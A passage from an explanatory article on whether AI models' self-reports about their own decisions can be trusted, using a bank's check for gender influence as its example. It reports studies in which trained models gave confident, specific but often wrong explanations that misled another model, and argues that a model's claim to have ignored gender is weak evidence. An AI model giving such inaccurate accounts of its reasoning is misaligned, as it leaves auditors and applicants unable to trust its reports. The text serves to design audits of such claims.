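| Learned preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models could not guess the random weights, so the trained models' reports must reflect something they learned along with the choices. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning a preference may also teach a model to describe itself as having it, so the reports need not come from introspection. Common sense could explain more of the results in the last two rows, which concern the models' ordinary ideas about what a customer would want.

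For someone who wants to know whether a weight is zero, a correlation of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. Weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58. If a reported weight predicts the actual one with correlation *r*, the typical error is

58 × √(1 − *r*²)

which is about 38 for *r* = 0.75 and 49 for *r* = 0.54. So a model could report a weight of 0 for gender while the true weight was 38. Gender is also a harder case than ceiling height, since nobody trains models to deny caring about ceilings.

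*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied a question closer to the one a bank would ask. The researchers had an AI agent find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to discover its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two variables. They then trained two Qwen models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour.

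The trained models improved on new conversations. They also improved at reporting whether a user's opinion or another hint had changed their answer, a kind of question absent from their training. This is the best evidence so far that training can make such reports useful beyond the cases it covers. But training models to give free-form explanations had mixed results. Some explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and these misled a strong model that used them to predict behaviour.

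The improvement also doesn't seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, did about as well as the trained Qwen models just by reading the conversation. This conflicts with what Binder and colleagues found, perhaps because they asked about simple properties of a short answer, while Karvonen and colleagues asked about causes. If the result holds for larger models, a bank could learn as much about the influence of gender by asking a different model as by asking the one that made the decision.

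### What has to accompany the statement

How much a statement proves depends on how often the model makes it when it is false. Suppose gender influences half of a model's decisions. The model claims to have ignored gender in 95% of the influenced decisions and in 98% of the others, and otherwise admits to using it. After a claim of compliance, the probability that gender influenced the decision is

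0.95 / (0.95 + 0.98) ≈ 49%

so the claim has lowered it by less than one percentage point. After an admission, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02), or about 71%. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry should exist for any model that nearly always claims compliance. An admission is a good reason to investigate, and a denial is hardly evidence at all.

A claim of compliance does show that the model processed the instruction well enough to write about it. If the model also names the reasons for its decision, it gives an auditor something to test. To learn whether the claim shows anything more, the bank could take a sample of real applications and do the following:

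1. Record the decision and ask the model whether changing the applicant's gender would have altered it.
2. In new conversations, run the same application with the other gender, with no gender, and with a harmless rewording as a control, several times each.
3. Compare how far gender moved the decisions that the model called unaffected with how far it moved the rest.
4. Repeat this for every prompt and context in which the bank will use the model.

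If gender influenced both sets of decisions equally, the statements are useless for this purpose. If it influenced the "unaffected" decisions much less, the statements are informative, but only for this model and these contexts. The bank would still base its overall conclusion on the pairs, because they measure the model's disposition, and would use the statements to choose individual cases for review.

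Such a test isn't possible for facts the model learned in training, such as economic growth in 2015, because editing the prompt can't remove them. An auditor could instead question a model like the one Zhang and Stadie trained on invented news articles that included the outcomes. If the model claimed to have ignored those outcomes but still forecast better than the copy that wasn't trained on them, there would be little reason to believe its claim to have ignored what it learned about 2015.
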